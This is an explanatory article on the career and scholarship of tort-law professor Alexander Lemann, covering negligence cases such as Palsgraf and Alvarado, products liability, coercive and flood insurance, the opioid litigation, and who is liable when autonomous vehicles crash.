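# The career and scholarship of Alexander B. Lemann, professor of tort law

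## Education, legal practice and teaching

Alexander B. Lemann is an associate professor at Marquette University Law School in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. He works mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever is legally responsible, and on insurance, which often pays the damages. Since 2019 he has also written about partly and fully self-driving cars.

Tort law matters for those cars because when one of them hits somebody, a court may have to decide whether the driver, the manufacturer or both must pay. American courts decide this mostly with tort rules much older than the technology. According to Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, carmakers argue that the driver-assistance systems now on sale need constant human oversight and that the driver is therefore fully responsible when something goes wrong. Robertson thinks they are probably mistaken about both what the law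 is and what it should be.

Other scholars have doubted whether judges and juries could understand a crash caused by software. Lemann addressed this doubt in *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All*, a January 2020 post on Marquette's faculty blog. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, had just finished its report on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Lemann found the programming and human errors behind the crash "all too simple." It was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, and ordinary ideas of carelessness seemed to fit it well enough, though later crashes may be harder to understand.

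### Career

Before turning to law, Lemann took an A.B. in the history of art and architecture at Harvard in 2006, then spent two years in New Orleans as deputy editor of *Preservation in Print*, the magazine of a historic-preservation group, according to his latest posted curriculum vitae. Several of his later articles concern flood risk. His time in New Orleans, which had flooded disastrously in 2005, may have led him to the subject, but he gives no reason in his CV for taking it up.

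Lemann earned his law degree (J.D.) in 2011 at Columbia, where he was a research assistant to Professor Robert Ferguson and an articles editor of the *Columbia Law Review*, one of the students who choose and edit the work of legal scholars. He interned with federal prosecutors in Brooklyn in the summer of 2009. His student note, which the review published in 2011, dealt with *parens patriae* suits, in which a state sues on behalf of its residents. It covered their removal from state to federal court under the Class Action Fairness Act, a 2005 statute that brought many large class actions into the federal system. He wrote about governments suing over harm to their residents again in a 2025 article on the opioid litigation.

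Lemann then held two clerkships, jobs in which a lawyer researches the cases before a judge and usually helps draft opinions. He clerked in 2011–12 for Judge Marsha S. Berzon of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and in 2013–14 for Judge Denise L. Cote of the federal trial court in Manhattan. From 2014 to 2015 he was a litigation associate at Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm where he had worked for two summers. He worked there on criminal investigations, civil litigation and arbitrations, according to Marquette Law School's *Alexander Lemann* page.

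He left practice in 2015 for a research fellowship at Georgetown University Law Center, a temporary post that gives future professors time to write. He also taught a seminar there on tort theory, the study of what tort law is for, and published his first articles on insurance. Marquette hired him as an assistant professor in 2017 and promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2023. He also chaired the insurance law section of the Association of American Law Schools that year.

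Some of his writing is for readers outside the academy. He has followed the lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance systems on the faculty blog, and in 2021 he wrote for *Slate* against higher flood-insurance premiums. Marquette Law School's alumni magazine printed material from Joseph A. Ranney's *The Burdens of All*, a social history of American tort law, along with Lemann's reaction to it (Marquette Law School, 2022).

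### Courses and casebook

Lemann teaches Torts, Evidence, Insurance, Products Liability and a seminar on current problems in tort law. He won Marquette Law School's James D. Ghiardi Award for Teaching Excellence in 2021 and 2026, although the school's page lists only the 2021 award. The school's *Marquette Lawyer Summer 2024* (2024) identifies Ghiardi, a 1942 graduate, as a professor emeritus.

In April 2026 he became a casebook author. A casebook, the standard American law-school text, collects edited judicial opinions with notes and questions, and its authors influence which cases students at other schools read. Owen and Davis (2020) wrote the eighth edition of *Products Liability and Safety* by themselves, and it already covered automated vehicles and the status of software as a "product". The ninth edition, *Products Liability and Safety, Cases and Materials* by Owen, Davis and Lemann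 (2026), adds material on artificial intelligence and social media applications, reorganizes the chapter on automotive litigation and gives more space to autonomous vehicles. The publisher credits the book to all three jointly, so the fact that Lemann joined for this edition does not show that he wrote the new vehicle material.

### Negligence: *Palsgraf* and *Alvarado*

People who sue over an accident usually claim negligence. Roughly, a person is negligent if they take a risk with the safety or property of others that a reasonable person would have recognized as too great, even if they did not mean to hurt anyone. The plaintiff must also prove that the carelessness was a cause of the injury and that real damage followed. In some cases all of this is true, but the careless act led to the injury in such a strange way that making the defendant pay seems wrong. The high point of Lemann's first-year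 course is the problem of where liability should end.

Lemann uses two cases about fireworks in his teaching, as he explains in *Judge Sykes in the Curriculum* (2026). The older is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), from New York's highest court. Two railroad guards helped a man carrying a package onto a moving train, one pulling and the other pushing. The package, about fifteen inches long and wrapped in newspaper, fell on the rails, and the fireworks inside exploded. The explosion knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, which struck Helen Palsgraf. A jury awarded her $6,000, but the high court overturned the award by four votes to three.

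Chief Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, treated negligence as a relation between two people. The guards may have wronged the man with the package, whose property they put at risk, but they had no reason to think a parcel wrapped in newspaper would endanger a woman standing many feet away. They had breached no duty to her, and "negligence in the air, so to speak, will not do." Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. On that view, the guards had wronged anyone their carelessness hurt, and liability had to be limited by proximate cause, a cause close enough to the injury for the law to count it.

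Andrews acknowledged that this limit involves a choice. Courts stop tracing consequences past a certain point, which he called "practical politics" rather than logic. His example was a New York rule about fires. If a railroad carelessly sets a haystack on fire and the sparks burn down both the owner's house and the neighbor's, the owner can recover and the neighbor cannot, even though the same act burned both houses.

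Lemann reports that Wisconsin students often find *Palsgraf* the most confusing thing they read all semester, and might fairly ask what the point is. So he assigns the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Alvarado v. Sersch* (2003) right after it. In that case, a property manager inspected an empty apartment in Madison on August 12, 1998, during the student moving season. His checklist included the cabinets, but he could not later remember checking them. The next day a painter found what looked like a candle in a kitchen cabinet. Another painter recognized it as a firework, and the crew moved it out of the way without telling the owner or the management company.

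On August 14, Dora Alvarado was called back to work to clean after a shift of ten or eleven hours. Her boss remarked on the "strange looking candle," which was red, white and blue and about six inches tall. Alvarado needed to keep the stove's pilot flame going while she cleaned but had forgotten her matches. So she lit the candle from the pilot, and it blew off most of her right hand.

She sued the owner and the management company, among others. The trial judge dismissed the claims against those two before trial, reasoning that they owed her no duty to guard against a danger they could not have foreseen. An appeals court agreed with the result but based it on public policy. That is the proper basis in Wisconsin, which follows Andrews's dissent. Everyone owes everyone ordinary care, but a judge may refuse liability on any of six policy grounds. Three of them mattered here: the injury may be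 too remote from the negligence, too far out of proportion to the defendant's fault, or too extraordinary in hindsight. The others concern unreasonable burdens on defendants, the risk of fraudulent claims, and claims with no sensible stopping point.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back for trial. The majority, in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, held that a jury should first hear what a reasonable inspection involves, and whether this one was meant to look for hazards or only for repairs and cleaning. A judge could weigh the policy grounds better once those facts were settled. The court did not hold that anyone was liable.

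Justice Diane Sykes, dissenting with one colleague, accepted the same six grounds and the same reliance on Andrews but disagreed about timing. She argued that nobody disputed what had happened in the apartment, so a judge could decide immediately that an injury from lighting a firework mistaken for a candle was too remote from a poor inspection. Waiting would lead to needless trials, she argued, and would also widen liability because most judges find it hard to throw out a jury's verdict.

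Lemann uses the pair partly to teach students that Wisconsin limits liability on policy grounds, whereas Cardozo limited it through duty. He also wants them to find exactly where the two *Alvarado* opinions disagree, which is easy to miss because both recite the same law. He calls the dissent "a gem" because it is shorter than the majority opinion, avoids rhetorical point-scoring, and raises valid concerns about the ruling's practical effects. His essay is one of seven by Marquette faculty on how they teach the writings of Sykes, a graduate of the school, so some warmth is to be expected. Lemann praises the quality of her argument without saying that she should have won. Her prediction of more trials and wider liability is plausible, but she gives no figures to support it.

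### Product defects

Alvarado's case depended on someone having been careless. A person injured by a defective product may have another claim, under strict liability, which can require the manufacturer to pay compensation even if it took every care. Strict liability is central to products liability, the part of tort law that holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for such injuries. The Wisconsin statute, reproduced by FindLaw, recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a badly welded brake line on a single car. A design defect is in the design itself and so affects every unit. The third kind, inadequate instructions or warnings, gives rise to a manufacturer's duty to warn, which means telling users about a product's dangers and how to avoid them.

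Design defects cause the most argument because there is no obvious standard for judging a product made exactly to plan. Courts have used two main tests. Under the consumer-contemplation test, as defined in CLM's *Wisconsin Product Liability Resources*, a product is defective if it was in a condition that its ultimate consumer would not have contemplated and that made it unreasonably dangerous to that person. Orton and Wegrzyn (2023) trace the test to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by a body of judges, professors and lawyers.

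The risk-utility test of the later *Restatement (Third)* is the rival to the consumer-contemplation test. The law firm Stafford Rosenbaum explains in *WI Supreme Court Risk Utility Test Does Not Replace Consumer Contemplation Test* that, under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and show that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. In *Murphy v. Columbus McKinnon* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court read the state's statute to require both a safer, reasonable alternative design and proof under the consumer-contemplation standard.

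An Arizona case that Lemann discussed in *As We Approach our Autonomous Future* (2020) helps show how the tests can give different results. A Jeep going over 60 miles an hour hit the back of a car that had stopped for traffic, injuring its driver, Varela, and killing her four-year-old daughter. Varela claimed that the Jeep's design was defective because it lacked automatic emergency braking, which detects a coming collision and stops the car if the driver does not. In 2014 the manufacturer included the feature on its two highest trim levels and sold it as an option on this Jeep's trim level, but the Jeep's driver had not bought it. A trial judge dismissed the suit because federal regulators had chosen not to require the feature, and an appeals court revived the suit in May 2020 without deciding whether the Jeep was defective.

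Varela could easily point to an alternative design, since the manufacturer was already selling one. Under a risk-utility test, the dispute would be over whether a Jeep without it was reasonably safe. The consumer-contemplation test looks less promising for her, because a buyer who declined the option could hardly have expected the car to brake by itself. Lemann saw a more basic question of whether a court should compare a car with the safest cars on the road or with the typical car that came before it. He had already discussed that question at length in *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability* (2019).

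### Levels of driving automation

Emergency braking helps a human driver at a single moment, while other systems take over far more of the driving. Engineers sort these systems on a six-level scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) notes that the federal road-safety agency has adopted the scale. At Level 0, a person does everything. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such person within its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 car needs no human input on any road.

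William Widen, a law professor, explained the difference between truly autonomous vehicles and driver assistance in everyday terms on the podcast Tech Refactored. He said the driver of a truly autonomous vehicle could nap in the back seat while the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, which nobody could safely do with driver assistance.

Where a driving system can operate is separate from whether it needs supervision, though Tesla's products show why the two are easy to confuse. Tesla's older system, Autopilot, was not supposed to operate on surface streets. Its successor, "Full Self Driving (Supervised)," works on all kinds of roads, including quiet residential ones. Lemann still classes both as Level 2 in his 2026 blog posts, including *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, because a human must supervise both.

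Lemann sometimes uses the term "autonomous vehicle" more loosely. His chapter "Lessons from the First Autonomous Vehicle Trial," due out in 2027, refers to *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a crash with Autopilot engaged, a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise. The need for supervision matters a good deal in court, because after a Level 2 crash the manufacturer can always blame the person who should have been watching. When a car needs no supervision, its passengers have done nothing wrong by looking away, so an injured pedestrian's claim depends much more on the vehicle and the companies behind it.

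## Insurance, flood risk, opioids and the purpose of tort law

Whether a carmaker or a driver should pay an injured pedestrian depends partly on the purpose of the payment. Tort scholars have three main views of that purpose, and an ordinary accident can illustrate how they differ. Suppose a driver going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. She sues and wins $50,000.

On the efficient-deterrence view, tort law exists to discourage harmful conduct at the lowest total cost to society, and the $50,000 the speeding driver pays the cyclist works as a price. Drivers who must pay for the harm their speeding does to others will slow down whenever that costs less than the crashes it prevents. The cyclist gets the money mainly to give her a reason to sue. On the corrective-justice view, the driver must repair the damage because this driver injured this cyclist. A $50,000 fine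 paid to the state would not fulfill that duty, even if it deterred other drivers just as much. Civil recourse theorists stress the cyclist's power to hold the driver to account, which she can choose whether to use.

If the victim forgives the speeding driver and never sues, a civil recourse theorist has no objection, but a deterrence theorist objects that the driver paid nothing. If a second driver takes the same street at the same speed and hits nobody, someone who cares only about deterrence has just as much reason to charge that driver, who created the same risk. But under tort law the second driver owes nothing, because there is no victim to compensate or answer to.

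### Coercive insurance

Telematics devices in cars record acceleration, braking and whether the car is over the speed limit on a particular road, so an insurer can penalize individual acts of bad driving as they happen. Lemann (2016), in *Coercive Insurance and the Soul of Tort Law*, used this technology to argue about what tort law is for. Scholars had long accepted that insurance compensates victims better than lawsuits do. They thought tort law was still necessary because insurance could not deter carelessness, and could even encourage it by paying for people's mistakes (moral hazard).

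Lemann argues that some insurance now does the same job as a tort rule. He calls insurance "coercive" where the law makes people buy it and the premium changes with each customer's acts. He classes it as a liability rule, roughly one that lets people impose a risk on others as long as they pay a price set by somebody else. He also argues that, for certain risks, coercive insurance is inherently more efficient than tort law because it abandons some of tort law's central features. Since tort law has those features, he concludes that efficient deterrence cannot be its best explanation and that ideas like corrective justice and civil recourse are needed.

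The second premise could be true in a case like the following, which uses invented numbers that are not Lemann's. Suppose speeding down a certain road adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a crash, and a crash does $200,000 of harm to other people. Speeding therefore adds $2 of expected harm per trip. If it saves the driver time worth only 50 cents, slowing down is efficient.

A driver who personally had to pay every victim in full would face an expected cost of $2 a trip and would slow down. But most drivers have liability insurance that pays victims for them. If a crash only raises the driver's premiums by $1,500, the expected cost of speeding is 1.5 cents a trip, so speeding is still worth it. An insurer can restore the incentive to slow down by adding $2 to the premium each time the device catches the car speeding on that road. A driver who sped there 200 times a year would pay an extra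 $400. A parent rushing an injured child to the hospital would still speed and pay the $2, which is the efficient result.

Of 1,000 drivers who each sped 200 times, about two would cause a crash, and the rest would owe nothing in tort. The insurer can charge all of them without an injury, a lawsuit or proof that speeding caused harm. If deterrence is the only aim, dropping those requirements has only benefits. But the $2 goes to the insurer, and nobody has found that the driver wronged anyone.

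Ben-Shahar (2023), writing on usage-based car insurance, reported that motor vehicle crashes in the United States cause roughly 40,000 deaths and close to five million injuries a year, and attributed the great majority of accidents to dangerous driving. But most American telematics programs have been voluntary, which lets reckless drivers decline the device, so the programs meet only part of Lemann's definition.

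A defender of efficient deterrence could reasonably reply that for most of tort law's history nobody could record how fast each car was going. Courts learned about careless driving when an injured person sued, so requiring an injury and a plaintiff may have been the most practical way to detect it. On this account, the features that now look wasteful were efficient when judges developed them, and the later invention of a better device is weak evidence of what the older system was for. Lemann's argument is more convincing about the present, because if people would still want to sue a driver whom an insurer had already charged the right price, they must want something besides deterrence.

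The argument also covers fewer accidents than the example may suggest. An insurer can monitor speeding, but it would struggle to monitor how carefully a property manager checks the kitchen cabinets. Tort law may still be the most efficient deterrent for such carelessness. If so, efficient deterrence is enough to explain its structure. Lemann limits his efficiency claim to certain risks, but he uses it to draw a conclusion about tort law as a whole.

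### Who actually pays

Lemann complained in 2016 that tort theorists had largely ignored what the new kind of insurance meant for them. Abraham and Sharkey (2024) made a similar complaint about ordinary liability insurance in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*, arguing that it plays a dominant role in tort cases but that theorists had not dealt with it adequately. They also proposed that judges explicitly consider evidence about whether a defendant could have insured against the risk.

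Their work complicates Lemann's contrast between tort law and insurance. When a driver injures a cyclist, the driver's insurer normally pays, so tort law in practice is already partly an insurance system. This weakens the deterrence theory, as the 1.5 cents in the example suggests. It also weakens the simplest version of corrective justice, in which the wrongdoer repairs the wrong, because the wrongdoer may pay nothing beyond a higher premium. Abraham and Sharkey think liability insurance can fit both families of theory. If they are right, showing that insurance matters does not decide between the two, and Lemann has to rely on his narrower claim about the features that coercive insurance leaves out.

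Baker's *What is Insurance for Tort Law?* (2025) is partly a response to Abraham and Sharkey. A review on the website Jotwell calls it a "welcome rejoinder" and credits Baker with acknowledging, as theorists rarely do, that an injury lawyer with a good plaintiff still needs an insured defendant. This is a problem for the view that tort law is valuable because it lets victims hold wrongdoers to account. A cyclist hit by an uninsured driver with no savings has the same legal power to sue as any other victim, but she may not find a lawyer willing to take her case. Compulsory car insurance, which Lemann treats as a rival to tort law, is also a major reason tort claims over car crashes are worth bringing.

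Even if tort law serves values that insurance cannot, it might not need damages to do so. Seidenberg (2026), in *Accountability Without Damages*, argues that accountability can be separated from compensation. Under his proposal, universal social insurance would pay for injuries, and victims would hold wrongdoers to account in a separate process modeled on tort law. He blames many of tort law's worst flaws, including defendants who cannot pay and the cost and delay of litigation, on its reliance on money damages. His proposal is compatible with Lemann's view that insurance alone leaves something out, but it makes that view a weaker reason for keeping tort law in its present form.

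### Flood insurance and paternalism

Lemann wrote about compulsory insurance before he wrote about telematics. In the title of Lemann (2015), *Rolling Back the Tide*, he calls for a move "toward an individual mandate for flood insurance," a legal requirement to buy it. By 2022 he was warning against one version of compulsory insurance.

In between, he wrote two articles on other parts of flood law. *Stronger Than the Storm* (2018) covers disaster law and rebuilding, including *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*. In that 1992 case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state that bars all valuable use of a piece of land must normally compensate the owner, even if it acted to protect the coast. This makes it expensive for governments to ban building on dangerous shorelines.

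Lemann's *Assumption of Flood Risk* (2019) begins with Hurricane Harvey, which dropped rain on the Houston area for four days. Several gauges there measured 26 percent more rain than the previous record for the continental United States. The title refers to a tort doctrine, assumption of risk, which can defeat the claim of a person who knew about a danger and chose to face it. Applied to floods, the doctrine raises the question of whether people who live in low-lying places have accepted what happens to them, though it is harder to say they knew the danger when a storm exceeds the record by so much.

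*The Promise and Peril of Paternalistic Approaches to Flood Risk* (2022) deals with the choice to live in flood-prone areas. Lemann summarized the article in a faculty blog post, *As Our Climate Changes, What Can Be Done about Flood Risk?* (2022). The federal National Flood Insurance Program, which insures most homes that have flood coverage, has owed money to the Treasury since 2005. Moving people out of flood-prone areas seems like an obvious part of the solution, but Congress has struggled greatly to pass the necessary reforms. Lemann blames a deep American hostility to paternalism, by which he means laws that override people's judgment about what is best for themselves.

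He thinks this hostility has some merit. There is no objectively correct way to weigh a family's attachment to a house or neighborhood against the expected cost of future floods. He compares the problem to diet, where food means too much to people for there to be one right way to eat. He also objects that forced moves would fall most heavily on poorer and historically minoritized communities because they face disproportionate flood risk, much as cigarette taxes fall mainly on people who can least afford them.

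Lemann therefore calls it a mistake to think that coercion is the only solution. He counts both forced relocation and mandatory flood insurance priced by each property's risk as coercion. He prefers better disclosure of flood risk and generous, simple buyouts for people who decide to leave. This sounds like a retreat from the 2015 title, though perhaps not a complete one, since a government could require everyone to buy flood insurance and still subsidize the price.

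Lemann's case is weakest on subsidies. A homeowner who pays less than the risk costs, in a program that is in debt to the Treasury, leaves part of the bill to taxpayers. Charging the full price could protect other people's money, which is not paternalism. The distinction between protecting others and protecting people from themselves may also explain why Lemann could see the efficiency of charging drivers for speeding and still object to charging families for living near water, since a speeding driver mainly endangers others. He does not make this comparison in the blog post.

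Lemann's argument was aimed at Risk Rating 2.0, a new pricing system for the National Flood Insurance Program, which has more than five million policies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2022) describes the system as the biggest change to how the program calculates premiums since it began in 1968. New customers began paying the new rates on October 1, 2021, and *Slate* published Lemann's piece the same day under the headline "Raising Flood Insurance Premiums Sounds Fair. It Isn't."

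The evidence on fairness is mixed. *Poor Homeowners Will Pay Less after Flood Insurance Overhaul*, in Scientific American, reported an analysis of government data that found the change would be costly for some affluent coastal communities, because the program would charge more for houses that are expensive to replace or exposed to rising seas. This weakens the comparison with cigarette taxes, at least for this reform. But a poor family whose own premium goes up would still be worse off, and the finding doesn't address the objection about value judgments.

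### The opioid cases

The 2016 article suggested that rights-based theories explain something about tort law that efficiency does not. In Lemann (2025), *The Opioid Litigation's Challenge for Tort Theory*, neither kind of theory does very well. According to Marquette Today's *Prof. Alex Lemann examines the opioid litigation's implications for tort theory*, he said he wrote it because there had been little discussion of how the opioid cases fit with basic theories of tort law. The article sorts theorists into utilitarians, who judge the law by whether it produces good results for society, and deontologists, who judge it by moral duties whatever the results. Efficient deterrence is a utilitarian theory, while corrective justice and civil recourse are deontological.

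The opioid litigation came in two waves. People who had become addicted sued the manufacturers on various theories, and by Lemann's account they all lost. Then cities, counties and tribal governments sued, mainly for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right held by the general public, such as the use of a highway. These suits did much better. Some failed, but others led to billions of dollars in settlements and judgments. Tobacco litigation had followed the same pattern thirty years earlier.

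A utilitarian can easily defend the governments' success. Opioid painkillers are useful, but their sale imposes costs on people who neither make nor take them, and a manufacturer that has to cover those costs has a reason to curb harmful overuse. The individual patients' defeats are harder for a utilitarian to justify, because compensating addicted patients would also have made manufacturers bear the cost of their products. The argument that patients could have avoided the harm at lower cost by taking the pills as directed is not very persuasive for an addictive drug.

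Deontologists have the opposite problem. The individual suits failed under doctrines built on autonomy, fault and responsibility, the same moral ideas that deontologists think tort law expresses. One such doctrine bars claims that rest on the plaintiff's own illegal act, such as getting pills by deceiving a doctor. But in the government suits, a county collects the money rather than the person who became addicted. Lemann argues that this seems to break the link between wrongdoer and victim that deontological theories depend on.

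Benjamin Zipursky, a Fordham law professor who developed civil recourse theory with John Goldberg, offers deontologists a way to avoid this problem. In *Pragmatic Conceptualism, Public Nuisance, and the American Opioid Litigation*, Zipursky (2026) argues that the governments' claims were fundamentally unsound under public nuisance law. He assesses the argument that there was no interference with a public right at all. He also argues that courts should not reshape the doctrine so that such plaintiffs can win, even if there are strong policy reasons for making the opioid companies pay. In his view, judges' power to develop tort law does not allow them to create regulatory schemes after the fact or shift selected public health costs onto defendants.

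If Zipursky is right about the doctrine, a theorist can treat the governments' success as a mistake that a theory of tort law need not explain. Much of the money also came from settlements, and a company may settle a claim it thinks is legally unsound to avoid a ruinous loss at trial. But Lemann was testing descriptive theories, which are supposed to account for what tort law does, and a theory that sets aside tens of billions of dollars in liability as an error does not fully do so.

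The 2025 article is consistent with the 2016 one. Lemann had argued that corrective justice and civil recourse are necessary to explain tort law, which leaves open whether they are enough. He seems to have been looking for a way to extend them, since his CV lists two 2022 talks titled "Representative Corrective Justice." The title may refer to how one party can seek repair on behalf of others, as a county does when it sues over its residents' addictions.

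### The route to autonomous vehicles

Lemann's CV shows that he presented the coercive insurance paper at Rutgers in October 2015 and at Georgetown that December, and published it in 2016. In 2019 the *Journal of Tort Law* invited him to contribute to a symposium called "new voices," and he wrote about autonomous vehicles and design defects. Neither his CV nor his Marquette Law School profile explains why he began writing about autonomous vehicles. The profile describes his main interest as the design of legal systems that address human responses to risk, which covers both floods and cars.

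There seems to be a common theme. The 2016 article was about technology that could make driving safer more efficiently than lawsuits could, and about what people would lose if only efficiency counted. Autonomous vehicles raise that problem again on a larger scale, because a manufacturer may be able to show that its cars prevent many deaths while a person injured by one of them still wants redress.

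Some experts wanted legislatures to replace negligence suits over autonomous vehicles with a scheme like workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault. Lemann advised caution in a 2022 essay for *Marquette Lawyer*, a response to Joseph Ranney's history of American tort law. He wrote that attempts to move car accident law away from fault had always failed, arguably because negligence matches common instincts about right and wrong and "the need to hold wrongdoers to account."

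Ranney's own account of one such failure points to a more practical cause. In 1932 a Columbia University research council proposed making car owners pay for accidents regardless of fault, with no damages for pain and suffering. A New York bill based on the plan failed in 1938, and no other legislature took it up. According to Ranney, the main obstacle was that car owners, unlike employers, could not pass the cost on to customers. Workers' compensation, which employers could fund this way, had already taken workplace accidents out of tort law. The maker of an autonomous vehicle can add the cost of injuries to the price of the car, so its position is much closer to an employer's than to that of a car owner in 1932.

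## Why the safety of autonomous vehicles should not decide liability

When Lemann began writing about autonomous vehicles in 2019, most tort scholars were looking for a liability rule that would speed the vehicles' adoption without removing manufacturers' incentive to keep improving them. Human error causes the vast majority of fatal crashes, so many people expected the technology to save tens of thousands of lives a year. These scholars often wanted to replace ordinary products liability, with proposals ranging from immunity for manufacturers to absolute liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a crash whether or not the vehicle was defective.

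Lemann argued in *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability* that the relative safety of autonomous vehicles should not affect whether their manufacturers are liable for a crash. On this view, an ordinary car is not defective merely because it relies on a human driver, even if a driverless car would be much safer. The maker of a defective autonomous vehicle is also not immune from liability merely because its vehicles prevent many other injuries.

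He supports both conclusions with the history of lawsuits over car design. By his account, courts have generally refused to hold manufacturers liable for older, more dangerous cars just because they lacked the latest safety features. They have also refused to accept a good overall record as an excuse for the makers of newer, safer cars. Lemann thinks that in these cases products liability law gives up an efficient result and instead provides redress to people wronged by a defective product.

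The article's abstract does not define the "scope problem," but the phrase seems to refer to how wide a range of other products a court should compare a design with. Some comparison is hard to avoid, since the risk-utility test requires a reasonable alternative design. But a court can ask whether a convertible's windshield frame should have been stronger without asking whether the buyer should have bought a sedan. Lemann rejects a very wide comparison, between human-driven and self-driving cars.

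### An example with 100 deaths

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year (the numbers here are invented and are not Lemann's). The city switches entirely to autonomous vehicles, and deaths fall to 10. Nine of those deaths would have happened under any reasonable design, but the tenth happened because the software ignored a working sensor.

Suppose that replacing ordinary cars with driverless ones cut deaths from 100 one year to 10 the next. If overall safety decided liability, the manufacturer of the driverless cars would owe nothing to a family whose relative was killed by a defect, because its vehicles had saved 90 people. Lemann would let that family sue over the defect. He would also protect the makers of ordinary cars from lawsuits based only on the fact that driverless cars would have prevented most of the first year's deaths.

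The tenth victim may be someone no human driver would have hit, so the victim's family may not have gained anything from the improvement. Tort law does not usually let people offset the harm they do to one person against the good they do for others. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still liable for carelessly leaving a sponge in one of them.

The other nine families are a harder case for Lemann. When people drove the cars, many bereaved families could sue a careless driver who had insurance. After the switch to autonomous vehicles, there may be no careless driver, and without a defect in the car the nine families may get nothing.

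It may also be hard to tell which deaths a defect caused. Suppose an expert testifies that braking earlier would have saved one of the nine, but that the same change would cause three fatal rear-end collisions elsewhere. The change would make the vehicle worse, and a court using the risk-utility test would have to consider that. Overall safety is therefore relevant to at least some questions in the case. Lemann's argument is most convincing if it limits only comparisons with human drivers and leaves courts free to compare one version of the software with another.

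### Cars without the latest safety features

Scholars worried about new liability for the makers of autonomous vehicles. In his 2020 post on Marquette Law School's blog, Lemann pointed out that they had paid much less attention to the makers of conventional cars, whose products might start to look defective by comparison. He gave the example of *Varela*, the suit over a Jeep sold without automatic emergency braking.

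The Arizona Supreme Court let Varela's suit go ahead in March 2022. Federal regulators had turned down a petition to require the feature in 2017, but Justice Montgomery (2022), in *Varela v. FCA US LLC*, found that they did so because they thought voluntary adoption was going well and writing a rule could take three years or more, not because they wanted to preserve manufacturers' freedom of choice. He wrote that a verdict for Varela might even give manufacturers a "complementary shove" toward making the feature standard.

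The court did not consider whether the Jeep was defective. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the feature cost automakers about $100, and one of Varela's lawyers complained that the company bundled it with a moonroof and leather seats. Fiat Chrysler blamed "an inattentive driver" and said it would raise its other defenses in the trial court. It is unclear how the suit ended.

The same court came much closer to answering Lemann's question on July 7, 2026. In December 2019, the driver of a Toyota 4Runner fell asleep, crossed the center line and badly injured Shawn Maywald. Maywald and his wife, whose lawyers included two of Varela's, argued that the 4Runner was defective because it had no lane departure warning, which alerts drivers drifting out of their lane. Toyota had not offered the feature on that model, even as an option.

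In *Maywald v. Toyota*, Justice Beene (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the 4Runner was not defective. A plaintiff must first show that a product is unsafe for normal use, and a sleeping driver is not using a car normally. Consumers expect a car to let them stay in their lane, he wrote, but they do not expect it to stop a careless driver from making mistakes.

Under Beene, once a plaintiff proves a defect, a court deciding whether it makes the product unreasonably dangerous should weigh the risks and benefits of the design as sold, rather than those of an alternative design. *Arizona Supreme Court Issues Major Products Liability Case* (2026), by Toyota's law firm, Bowman and Brooke, quotes the court's reason, which is that manufacturers would otherwise in effect have to include "every feasible safety feature." Some comparison with other designs may still be allowed, because the availability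 of safer products remains on the court's list of factors.

*Maywald* strongly supports Lemann's view of ordinary cars. If a car is not defective for lacking a warning chime, it is hard to see how it could be defective for lacking a computer that does all the driving. The decision also makes claims like Varela's much harder to win in Arizona, although the manufacturer of her Jeep did sell the missing feature.

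But Beene relied on drivers' duty to control a car and on what they expect from it, and those expectations change. The appeals court in *Maywald* thought lane departure warning was not yet common enough for consumers to expect it. Lemann noted in 2020 that automatic emergency braking was gradually becoming universal on new cars. Once nearly every car has it, buyers may reasonably assume that their next car will too.

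Courts have raised the standard in this way before. *Commuting to Mars* (Calo, 2019) describes two Washington State negligence cases about vehicles going through barriers. In 1928 the state's supreme court found that a county was not negligent for failing to build guardrails strong enough to stop a car. Forty years later it sent a similar claim against a railway to a jury, because materials had become stronger and cheaper. Lemann's principle needs some account of when a new safety feature becomes an ordinary one.

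The history may also be weaker evidence against efficiency than he suggests. New safety features are often expensive and unreliable at first, and judges are poorly placed to decide when every car should have one, so waiting to require them may be efficient. In some cases, the reason for waiting had little to do with tort law. Montgomery discusses *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the U.S. Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraint systems.

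### The Uber crash in Tempe

Lemann also applied his argument to the four deaths that autonomous vehicles had caused by 2019. The abstract does not name them, but the Uber crash in Tempe was almost certainly one, and the others probably involved Tesla's Autopilot. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), counted at least four deaths of Tesla drivers who were relying on Autopilot, when consumers could not buy a car above Level 2 automation.

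The Tempe crash is a useful test because federal investigators worked out in detail what went wrong. Lemann reviewed their findings on Marquette Law School's blog. Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was crossing an unlit stretch of road away from any crosswalk. She had taken methamphetamine and marijuana and did not react to the car. The car's sensors detected her five and a half seconds before the crash. It hit her at 39 mph, or about 57 feet a second, so she was roughly 300 feet away when the sensors detected her.

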